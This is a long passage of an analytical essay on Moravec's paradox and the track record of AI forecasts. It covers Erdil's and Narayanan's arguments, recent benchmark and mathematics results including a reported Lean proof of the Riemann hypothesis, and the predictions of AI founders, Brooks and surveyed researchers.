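Part of the reason is that people feel effort mainly in what they do consciously. A child learns long multiplication as a list of steps, which a programmer can type into a computer. But nobody learns to see cats that way, and people can explain little of how they do it. This was a severe problem when programmers wrote every rule by hand, but it matters much less for a neural network, which learns from labelled pictures. Robots still have trouble with ordinary objects in the era of neural networks, though, so the difficulty of putting rules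 into words can't fully explain the paradox.

### Old skills and new ones

Moravec's own explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve the parts of animal brains that handle sensing and movement, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called abstract thought "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed that it works only because much older, mostly unconscious abilities support it. Seeing and moving feel easy because people are extremely good at them. Moravec concluded that reasoning is not especially difficult in itself, and that it feels hard because people are still beginners at it.

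Erdil sees something important in this, but thinks age alone can't explain the pattern. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He therefore adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have brought a large advantage in survival or reproduction. An animal that communicates well gains little if others of its species communicate badly, so selection for communication was weak until human culture began to develop rapidly. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but general reasoning is too new to meet the first. The explanation also assumes there was room for improvement, since extra time doesn't help once evolution has found the best design.

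Erdil then explains why people misjudge these skills. When natural selection has acted strongly on an ability for a long time, nearly everyone has a good version of it. Nobody has a metabolism ten times more efficient than their neighbour's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times more productive than another. People judge how hard a task is by comparing themselves with the best performers, and where the gap is small they conclude that the task is easy. In Erdil's view, this is why people rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than muscle control, when the true order is the reverse.

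Forecasters can measure the gap between an average person and the best people after the same amount of training. The larger the gap, the earlier they should expect machines to take over the task. Erdil offers this as one signal among many, and it is sometimes wrong. Almost every adult plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, so the gap is zero and the measure predicts late automation, but evolution had nothing to do with that skill and the game is trivial to program. The measure makes the opposite error with football. An average person who trained as much as a top professional would still be far worse, so it predicts early automation, but football depends on exactly the skills that Erdil expects machines to acquire late.

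### What a genome can store

It is tempting to picture evolution as a very long training run whose results every baby inherits. If that were right, a newborn would start life with something like a finished program for seeing. Erdil argues that the genome is much too small for this:

1. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If the strength of each one takes a single byte to record, the full set takes 100 terabytes.
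2. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which is two bits of information, so the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.
3. The settings of the synapses therefore need roughly 130,000 times more space than the genome has.

At two bits per base pair, the genome holds more than the 400 megabytes Erdil gives, but still far too little to specify the strength of every connection in the brain. Even at one bit per synapse, enough to record only whether a connection is strong or weak, the settings would need about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. Much of the genome also has other functions, and people share a good deal of it with plants, which have no nervous system.

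Erdil concludes that the genome can specify only the brain's general layout, the procedure by which it learns, and some basic instincts. The values of individual synapses have to come from experience after birth. The argument still allows for a fair amount of inheritance, because a short rule can produce a large structure if the structure repeats. A foal walks within hours of birth, so it clearly doesn't learn everything from scratch. But a genome can't hold a separate, arbitrary value for each synapse, and a trained neural network consists of such values.

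Evolution passed on a good way of learning from new experience, along with eyes and hands that suit it, but very little of the experience itself. Moravec's description of the brain as holding a billion years of encoded experience therefore needs amending. The teenager who learns to drive in ten hours has inherited that way of learning and has also had about sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving.

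AI systems already use at least as much computing as a brain and far more data, yet they still fall short of people at many tasks. Erdil infers from this that the brain's advantage lies in its algorithms, at least for the old skills. For newer skills, AI can have the advantage. Many language models, for example, can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them. If Erdil is right, software is the last requirement to be met for seeing and handling things, and developers can partly make up for worse algorithms with more data, which is easier for language than for robots.

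Erdil used this reasoning to predict the order in which machines would take over different kinds of work, though he gave no dates. He expected them to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, along with software engineering, writing, composing, digital art and much of the remote work of senior managers. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to follow later. He did not count teachers and pharmacists among the late jobs because, although they usually work in person, they don't need unusual dexterity.

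Jacob Schaal applied the theory to the whole American labour market in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025). He had three language models score about 19,000 job tasks on four factors: how much people's performance varies, how much data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and how large the brain's algorithmic advantage is. Management, engineering and science ranked as the most exposed to automation, and construction, agriculture and maintenance as the least. This is not an independent test of Erdil's order, because Schaal told the models which factors to score and used debugging software as an example of a task with plenty of data. But his ranking correlates negatively with three that economists built before language models became widespread, which shows how far expectations have moved.

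### Which tasks people count

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, rejects the paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (Narayanan, 2026), he points out that nobody has tested it. A fair test would take a sample of all tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for machines, and plot the results. He argues that AI researchers think only of tasks that interest them, and that these come from two of the four possible groups (easy or hard for people, and easy or hard for machines).

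| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or stock prices; reading undeciphered ancient scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and machines (top left) without anyone remarking on it. Tasks that are hard for both (bottom right) attract little serious work because there is so little progress to report. Researchers are interested in football, which is easy for people but hard for machines (top right), because people show that it is possible. Companies are interested in web search, which is hard for people but easy for machines (bottom left), because it makes people more productive. Considering only these last two groups will show a strong negative relationship between difficulty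 for people and difficulty for machines, whatever the full set of tasks looks like.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, made a related complaint five years before *Mind Children*. *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (Newell, 1983) describes how researchers split into two camps around 1960. One worked on recognising patterns, and the other, which became the field of AI, worked on games, puzzles and theorems. Each camp chose the tasks that best suited its tools. The AI researchers thought recognition was intellectually shallow, and Newell says this is why a "myth" grew up that higher reasoning is easy to automate and the abilities people share with animals are hard to automate.

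Since 2025 several groups have measured difficulty for people and machines on the same tasks, and the results count against the popular version of the paradox, that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compares people with three families of AI models on mazes, Sudoku, Minesweeper and two other kinds of puzzle. The puzzles that people found harder also tended to be harder for the models, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. The average correlations between models were similar, from 0.60 to 0.72. Some pairings, such as people and GPT on Sudoku, had only a weak correlation.

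The exceptions look more like what Moravec described. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test in which AI agents operate a computer through its screen, 76 per cent of the tasks rated hard for people were also rated hard for agents. But 44 per cent of the tasks rated easy for people were also hard for agents, typically because they need close timing between seeing and acting. In *CogToM* (2026), a test of social reasoning, most kinds of question were about as hard for models as for people. But on a few kinds, two human experts always agreed on the answer and the models got fewer than 30 per cent right.

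METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) helps reconcile these findings. METR, which tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In software, tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. But in mid-2025 the horizon was roughly one to three hours for software, science questions and mathematics contests, and 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. One suggested cause was that the models often misclicked. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was doubling about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months in software and reasoning.

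So human difficulty predicts machine difficulty fairly well within one kind of task but badly between kinds. Mathematics problems that take people longer are harder for models, but a model that solves an hour-long problem may fail at a computer task that takes a person a minute of clicking. Narayanan's objection defeats the claim that what is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa. It is weaker against Erdil, who rejects the idea that the two difficulties are unrelated and whose argument requires only a difference between old skills and new ones. But none of these studies uses the fair sample of tasks that Narayanan wants. METR itself warns that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easier for developers to improve on.

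### Mathematics in 2026

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines. The systems that impressed Moravec, such as a 1970s program that planned how to stack blocks, worked only in closed domains, where someone has specified all the rules. In open-ended fields such as law and scientific research, Narayanan wrote, reasoning that could replace human experts was "still very much unsolved". He suspects that there is no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on. He says that much of his writing is based on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth.

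Both views have since faced a hard test in mathematics. AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, as Fortune (2026) reports. That August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how an employee had asked the company's AI, Claude, to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The company called the challenge unreasonable. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding result on a related problem.

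On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirming that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independently written checkers accept it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. Mathematicians thus knew that the proof was correct well before they could explain it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also offers a 265-page draft guide for human readers, but the guide still rests on thirteen statements it doesn't prove.

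As Erdil forecast, machines reached the top of mathematics while robots were still bad at housework. In March 2026, Il Post's *Una cosa che i robot proprio non sanno fare* (2026) still presented folding laundry as the thing that robots really can't do. Selective reporting is a reasonable worry, since companies choose which successes to announce and might be picking famous problems that happen to suit AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Moravec had also named the skills of a one-year-old in advance, in 1988, as hard to give machines.

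The proof counts against Narayanan's view that superhuman reasoning is a myth, at least in mathematics, because no mathematician had managed it in 167 years. It also complicates his account of which tasks researchers work on. In August the Riemann hypothesis was hard for both people and machines, so by his account it should not have interested researchers, but Anthropic tried it and published the failure.

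It is less clear how much of the reasoning was open-ended. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude and chose the line of attack, although he says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Other results needed less help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Before the Riemann proof, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Axios that Claude could do interesting research and not only solve problems people give it (*AI is changing math*, 2026). Noam Brown of OpenAI was more cautious about his company's model, saying that it wasn't building new branches of mathematics, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Some of the machines' ideas also came from people. In September OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under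 an outside force, and Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster credits the key ideas to two mathematicians, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba.

Another of Narayanan's suggestions did much better. He proposed that AI reasoning may be limited by a lack of verifiers, meaning ways to tell quickly and accurately whether an answer is right. A program can play millions of games of chess and learn the result of each one, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that way. Mathematics now has an excellent verifier in Lean, so if he is right, it should be among the first kinds of research that AI can do well. Yudkowsky, who is far more alarmed about AI than Narayanan, expects much the same pattern. He thinks the methods behind the proof should extend to anything that developers can definitely test.

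Work that is harder to check has changed less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't do eight hours of an experienced professional's ordinary work, because it performs more like a new hire who lacks the background. Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

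Mathematics is both new in evolutionary terms and easy to check, so machines' success at it can't show whether Erdil's explanation or Narayanan's is better. Senior management would be more informative. Erdil expects machines to take over large parts of it early because it is a recent skill at which people differ enormously, but a strategy may take years to prove right or wrong. If AI becomes excellent at everything with a quick test and stays mediocre at running companies, Narayanan's explanation will look like the better one. Laundry is useful for the opposite reason, since handling cloth draws on very old skills and a camera can show whether a shirt is folded. However, each attempt takes a robot much longer than checking a short proof takes a computer, which can check many in the time it takes to fold one shirt.

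Narayanan warned against assuming that robots will stay bad at skills people find easy. Computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until its performance improved sharply around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but they had not yet been run on graphics chips. Narayanan thinks a similar breakthrough in robotics could come tomorrow. This is a sensible warning, but it can't be credited as a forecast because it is compatible with a breakthrough at any date.

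Erdil now expects progress there too. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he predicts that by 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, though his median date for full automation is 2040. If the laundry forecast is right, the solution to the most famous problem in mathematics and robots that can fold laundry will have arrived within about a year of each other. Erdil's theory would then have predicted the order correctly but been of little help with the dates. Forecasters did no better at dating the mathematical proof. Mowshowitz notes that a week before it appeared, forecasts on the site Metaculus still put it at around 2035.

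## Dated predictions by named forecasters

Researchers have predicted dates for human-level machines since the 1950s, and most of the early dates have passed without such a machine. Few of these failures count against the existence-proof argument, because the founders of AI mostly based their predictions on the success of the programs they had just written.

### The founders, 1955 to 1970

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, a plan for ten people to study the subject for two months in 1956. They conjectured that researchers could in principle describe all of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to imitate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve.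 They expected the summer's work to produce only "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems, which is too vague to mark right or wrong.

The Dartmouth group took its list of goals from human abilities, but based its optimism on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group conceded that computers might be too slow and have too little memory for many of the brain's higher functions, but considered the inability to write good enough programs the major obstacle. In fact, it lacked both the programs and the computers. Nathaniel Rochester, one of the group's four members, had been in charge of designing the IBM 701, which had about 74,000 binary digits of memory, while Turing had thought the imitation game might need a billion.

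Another of the four, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later explained what the human example proves. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources for Open Philanthropy, quotes Shannon telling a panel in 1961 that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly. Shannon added that the imitation might run far more slowly than the original, and that somebody would first have to describe the brain in complete detail, which nobody could do. He expected engineers to have small enough components within a decade, but he gave no date for the design, which he warned might be "something very difficult for humans to invent".

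Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, was much bolder. In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, he said that machines could already think, learn and create. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes his forecast that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He also predicted that within ten years computers would write music that critics admired and become world chess champion, though the chess title took forty years.

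Chess mattered because many early researchers believed that the principles behind great chess were the principles behind all intelligence. Deep Blue played great chess but had none of a person's other abilities, such as holding a conversation or crossing a road. The researchers' belief depended on the human example. People who play chess well can also do these other things, so a machine that played as well might seem likely to have most of a person's other abilities too.

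Simon's most famous forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually quote it from *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. It was badly wrong on either date. Langlois's *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), an economist's study of the 1960 essay, quotes Simon's reasons. Programmers had learned to write complex information-processing programs, and engineers were quickly automating factory and clerical work. Simon concluded from these two trends that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than twenty-five years". He thought human-level machines were possible because he believed that thinking consists of manipulating symbols, which computers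 can do, but he based the date on the trends.

The rest of the essay is better than its most quoted line, which predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980. Simon expected machines to match the brain's problem-solving within a decade, but thought engineers were "much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs". Moravec described roughly the same order 28 years later, but this order is hard to reconcile with the 1980 prediction.

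Simon didn't expect mass unemployment. He reasoned that if computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but only a hundred times faster than stenographers, companies would employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. People would keep the jobs in which their disadvantage was smallest, including work on rough ground and face-to-face customer service. Langlois thinks this part of the forecast has held up remarkably well.

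Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, reasoned much as Simon did. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". As evidence he listed programs that played games, learned to play them, worked on abstract mathematics and dealt with ordinary language. A generation later, in the 1990s, machines were still far from this. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 magazine article that named this mistake the "first-step fallacy". People who commit it see a simple program work and assume that they are already on the way to a useful, intelligent machine.

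A more extreme forecast, from 1970, probably shouldn't count against Minsky. In *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach's article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot, Shakey, could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled agreeing with McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, so Minsky's view in 1970 is uncertain.

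Among the founders, the mathematician I.J. Good most clearly argued from the human example. In 1962 he pointed out that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He inferred that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine like a baby would then cost many times more but probably be feasible, and one like the baby Newton would cost only a little more. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

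Good assumed that whatever took evolution a short time would be easy for engineers, which is close to the inference that Shulman and Bostrom question. But he drew only the order of the steps from evolution. He offered the year "for what it is worth" and later changed it. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years.

### Counting the predictions

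*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a large collection of predictions to find out how well people predict AI in general, which a few famous failures can't show. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the middle if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance.

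The forecasters often disagreed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. This range accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 they attributed to other people. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's own expected death, so the data did not support the old joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

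The best-known result of Armstrong and Sotala's paper, that experts are no better than non-experts at predicting when AI will arrive, came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. It had one for how each person reached their prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the possible entries. An expert who cited a calculation could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks all appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

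Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, gives the results in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* For *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, it also removed duplicates and doubtful entries from the data and added a few missing predictions, leaving 65. The last column of the table uses the cleaned data.

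| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | about 2030 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

Occupation clearly makes a difference, although the groups are small and the last two medians come from six people each. AGI researchers may expect early dates because they know more about the problem. But AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out that people who already think AGI is near are also more likely to become AGI researchers. The dates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

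The cluster about twenty years ahead survived the correction in every group except the last. Many people suspect that forecasters like this distance because it makes their work seem relevant while nobody can prove them wrong during their careers. A more innocent explanation is that a reasonable forecast can stay the same distance ahead. Someone who always thinks that AI has a 3 per cent chance of arriving in any given year will always put the even-odds date about 23 years away. The weakness of such a forecast is that decades of research have not changed the yearly figure.

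Armstrong and Sotala also made too much of the similarity between the failed predictions and the rest, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. By 2012, a prediction made in 2000 for 2010 had failed, but one made in 2000 for 2050 could not have failed yet. Short-range predictions are therefore overrepresented among the failures, however forecasters arrived at them. If the full set still shows the same pattern, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones, so the similarity is no evidence that new forecasters are repeating old errors.

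Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper separates "grind", progress that comes from applying money and work, from "insight", progress that needs a new idea. This distinction has held up better than the paper's statistics. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but hardly anybody can predict when an insight will come. Their example of such an insight is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who forecasts from computing power therefore has to show that no new insight is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step.

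### Which predictions people remember

A search for published predictions misses researchers who never published one. According to Muehlhauser, the vast majority of early AI papers did not indicate how soon their authors expected human-level machines, and researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

The effect seems to be large. In AI Impacts' data, all six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than thirty years away. In 1972, however, the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed more than sixty British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, and only 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years. About 42 per cent thought it would take more than fifty. The form offered no choice between twenty and fifty years, so the median of fifty is rough, but these scientists were still more cautious than the six people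 in the data. More recently, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later.

About 70 per cent of the collection's predictions come from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, and a series of interviews by the blogger Alexander Kruel. MIRI, which commissioned the search, had grown partly out of the futurist circle. For 1971 to 1992, the searchers found only three predictions, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all based on extrapolating computing power. The record is therefore good evidence that people who published early dates were too optimistic, but much weaker evidence about what AI researchers as a whole believed.

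### Hubert Dreyfus and the sceptics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the optimists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He described a pattern in which early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and he expected the same of the optimism of 1965. He argued that existing programs could not handle the ambiguity of human language, which people resolve using context, and that people recognise objects through unconscious processes very different from what those programs did.

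Most of this was right. By the mid-1970s, researchers had found that their methods worked mainly on carefully simplified problems. Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's report weak, but decided that its criticisms were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers of the time hardly answered it, and often misrepresented it when they did.

Dreyfus wrongly treated the limits of 1965 programs as lasting. His observation that "no chess program can play even amateur chess" was true when he wrote it, as RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) notes, but it soon became false. He also suggested that digital computers might be near their limits and that researchers should, in the long run, think about non-digital machines. However, the neural networks that now recognise objects and cope with ambiguous sentences run on digital chips.

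Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus, who often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one that followed hand-written symbolic rules. On that reading, the success of neural networks supports Dreyfus, since they succeeded by abandoning such rules. But it doesn't justify his advice to look beyond digital machines. Dreyfus underestimated the chance that researchers would find better methods for the same kind of machine, while Simon had assumed that the methods of 1960 would keep improving until they could do everything.

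Judging the early sceptics by Dreyfus alone also makes them look wiser than they were. Few people remember Mortimer Taube, a librarian who published a critique of AI in 1961, four years before Dreyfus. Taube argued that Gödel's theorem ruled out machine intelligence, and that translating between languages requires intuition, which computers can't have. Muehlhauser replies to the first claim that if a brain can be intelligent without violating Gödel's theorem, there is no reason a machine couldn't be. The second claim has failed, because computers now routinely translate between languages.

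### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and co-founder of a company that has sold millions of cleaning robots, made his predictions unusually easy to check. His *My Dated Predictions*, posted on 1 January 2018, covers cars, space travel, and robots and AI, and he promised to review the predictions every January until 2050. In his *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks wrote that he was responding to hype that had convinced people that truck drivers, for example, were about to lose their jobs. His method starts from the observation that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after someone first demonstrates it, and it doesn't depend on whether people can do a task.

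Most of the predictions use the form "no earlier than", or NET, so "NET 2028" means that the event won't happen before 2028. Brooks writes "BY" for an event he expects by a certain year and "NIML" ("not in my lifetime") for anything he doesn't expect before 2050. As the years pass, he colours each date to show whether it was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, without changing the original wording.

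In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up "pretty well", though overall he had been "a little too optimistic". Many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he gave early verdicts on seven more. He counted six as correct and conceded that he had been too optimistic in predicting that companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. One of the six was that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He wrote that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated even one of these tasks. Nineteen predictions remain open, including five marked "not in my lifetime".

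Brooks predicted the pace of change in AI better than the method that would drive it. He didn't foresee language models, though his own answer to whether he had was "No and yes". In 2018 he predicted that people would agree on the "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published the key paper. Language models became the next big thing in 2023, and the paper that introduced the transformer had appeared in June 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea what the big thing would be and was lucky with the year. He also predicted that, no earlier than 2023, laboratories would demonstrate a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context, and that companies would deploy one in 2025. This describes today's chatbots reasonably well, and the dates are roughly right.

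Like Simon and Minsky, Brooks has made forecasts about machines matching general human ability, but his have hardly been tested. He expects no AI with a continuous existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, and no robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. For a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does, his prediction is "not in my lifetime". Advances in mathematics won't settle any of these predictions, because all three concern machines that operate in the world rather than answer questions.

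A "no earlier than" prediction favours cautious forecasters because it fails only if the event comes early. It counts as correct even if the event comes fifty years late or never. Brooks now considers his two 2018 dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic", yet expects to mark both as "not wrong" in the 2030s. A "by" prediction fails if the event comes late, but Brooks made only one about a machine ability, dexterous robot hands by 2040, and added "I hope!" A "no earlier than" prediction is still informative when other people expect the event sooner. In 2018, some readers took offence at his view that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of American sales before 2027. The electric share in 2025 was below 8.5 per cent.

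Brooks also grades his own predictions, and forecasters tend to grade themselves generously. In 1994 Simon maintained that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess. Nine volunteers judged the predictions for 2009 in a 1999 book by Kurzweil, and 42 per cent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". A review that Kurzweil commissioned found 102 of 108 correct.

Brooks is more critical of himself than that, but he has adjusted his rules. He added a category called "hemming and hawing" for technology that seems to have arrived early but doesn't work as its makers promised, for example because people still help it remotely. This can protect a prediction that a stricter judge might mark wrong. He has also made a test harder for himself. When he checked his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach fifty large American cities before 2028, he agreed to count services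 with remote helpers, and still expected to be right.

Brooks's newer predictions leave even more to his judgment. In 2025 he forecast that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". Unlike most of his 2018 predictions, this one will fail if progress is faster than he expects at any time in the next decade. But "pathetic" has no agreed measure. A robot could fold laundry at human speed, as Erdil expects by 2027, and still have hands that Brooks would call pathetic.

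## What surveys of AI researchers expected, task by task

A survey can collect forecasts from researchers who would never have published one, and if it asks about particular tasks, anyone can check many of the answers within a few years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of this kind from mid-2016. The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied.

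The survey asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Most of the questions set a human standard, which varied by task. A laundry robot had to match the median employee of a clothing store, a translation program had to match someone fluent in both languages but not trained as a translator, and a two-legged robot had to beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets.

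The team asked about the same 32 tasks again in 2022, when 738 researchers replied, and in 2023, when 2,778 did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports both rounds. Each respondent saw only a few of the tasks, so the 2016 forecast for laundry comes from 30 people and the forecast for the run from 28. In 2023, each task had about 250 answers.

### Ten of the tasks

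The table gives two dates for 2016 because there are two ways to combine the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve of rising probability to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the median answer for each task in 2016 and 2022. The fifth column covers only respondents who were asked for a number of years. It shows how much the average number of years until a 50 per cent chance changed between 2022 and 2023, excluding extreme answers.

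| Task | 2016, averaged curve | 2016, median | 2022, median | Change in wait by 2023 | Outcome and standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an object after seeing one labelled picture | 2025 | 2024 | 2027 | 1.2 years shorter | Not by 2023 |
| Turn a short video of a scene into a video from a new angle | 2028 | 2026 | 2027 | 1.9 years shorter | Disputed: 2021, or not by 2023 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 | 2.7 years shorter | Disputed: 2022, or not by 2023 |
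| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023 | 2027 | 2.7 years shorter | Not by 2023; deployment by 2026 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 1.2 years shorter | 2023, test parity |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2.5 years shorter | 2021, demonstration |
| Find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2066 | 2037 | 0.1 years longer | Partly: major proofs by 2026, often of problems people chose |
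| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | 2021–22 | 2027 | 0.7 years shorter | Not by March 2026 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 | 0.4 years longer | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | 2026 | 2032 | 3.5 years shorter | Not by 2023 |

The verdicts up to 2023 are Alexander's, so "not by 2023" doesn't cover the three years since. Two are marked as disputed because he counts speech transcription and the new camera angle as achieved when scoring the 2016 survey, but as still to come when scoring the 2022 survey. Computers now translate as a routine service, but that is a different standard from matching a fluent amateur on most kinds of text in most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech.

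### Laundry before theorems

The respondents got the order of some important tasks backwards. In 2016 they expected robots to fold laundry in about 6 years and assemble LEGO in about 8, and AI to drive trucks by 2027. They expected AI to take 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university mathematicians, and 43 years to prove publishable theorems. They mostly expected the physical tasks to come first, the reverse of what Moravec's paradox suggests.

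They still did so in 2023. In a preprint on that round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report forecasts for the tasks that respondents thought would take longest. Respondents expected it to take 17 years before a robot could wire a new house, 22 before AI could write publishable theorems, and 27, or until 2050, before it could solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Claude helped to prove one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, in 2026. The task was to find a solution "without more input from humans", so on a strict reading a proof guided by a mathematician might not count. But a forecast of 2050 would look far too late even if an unaided solution took several more years.

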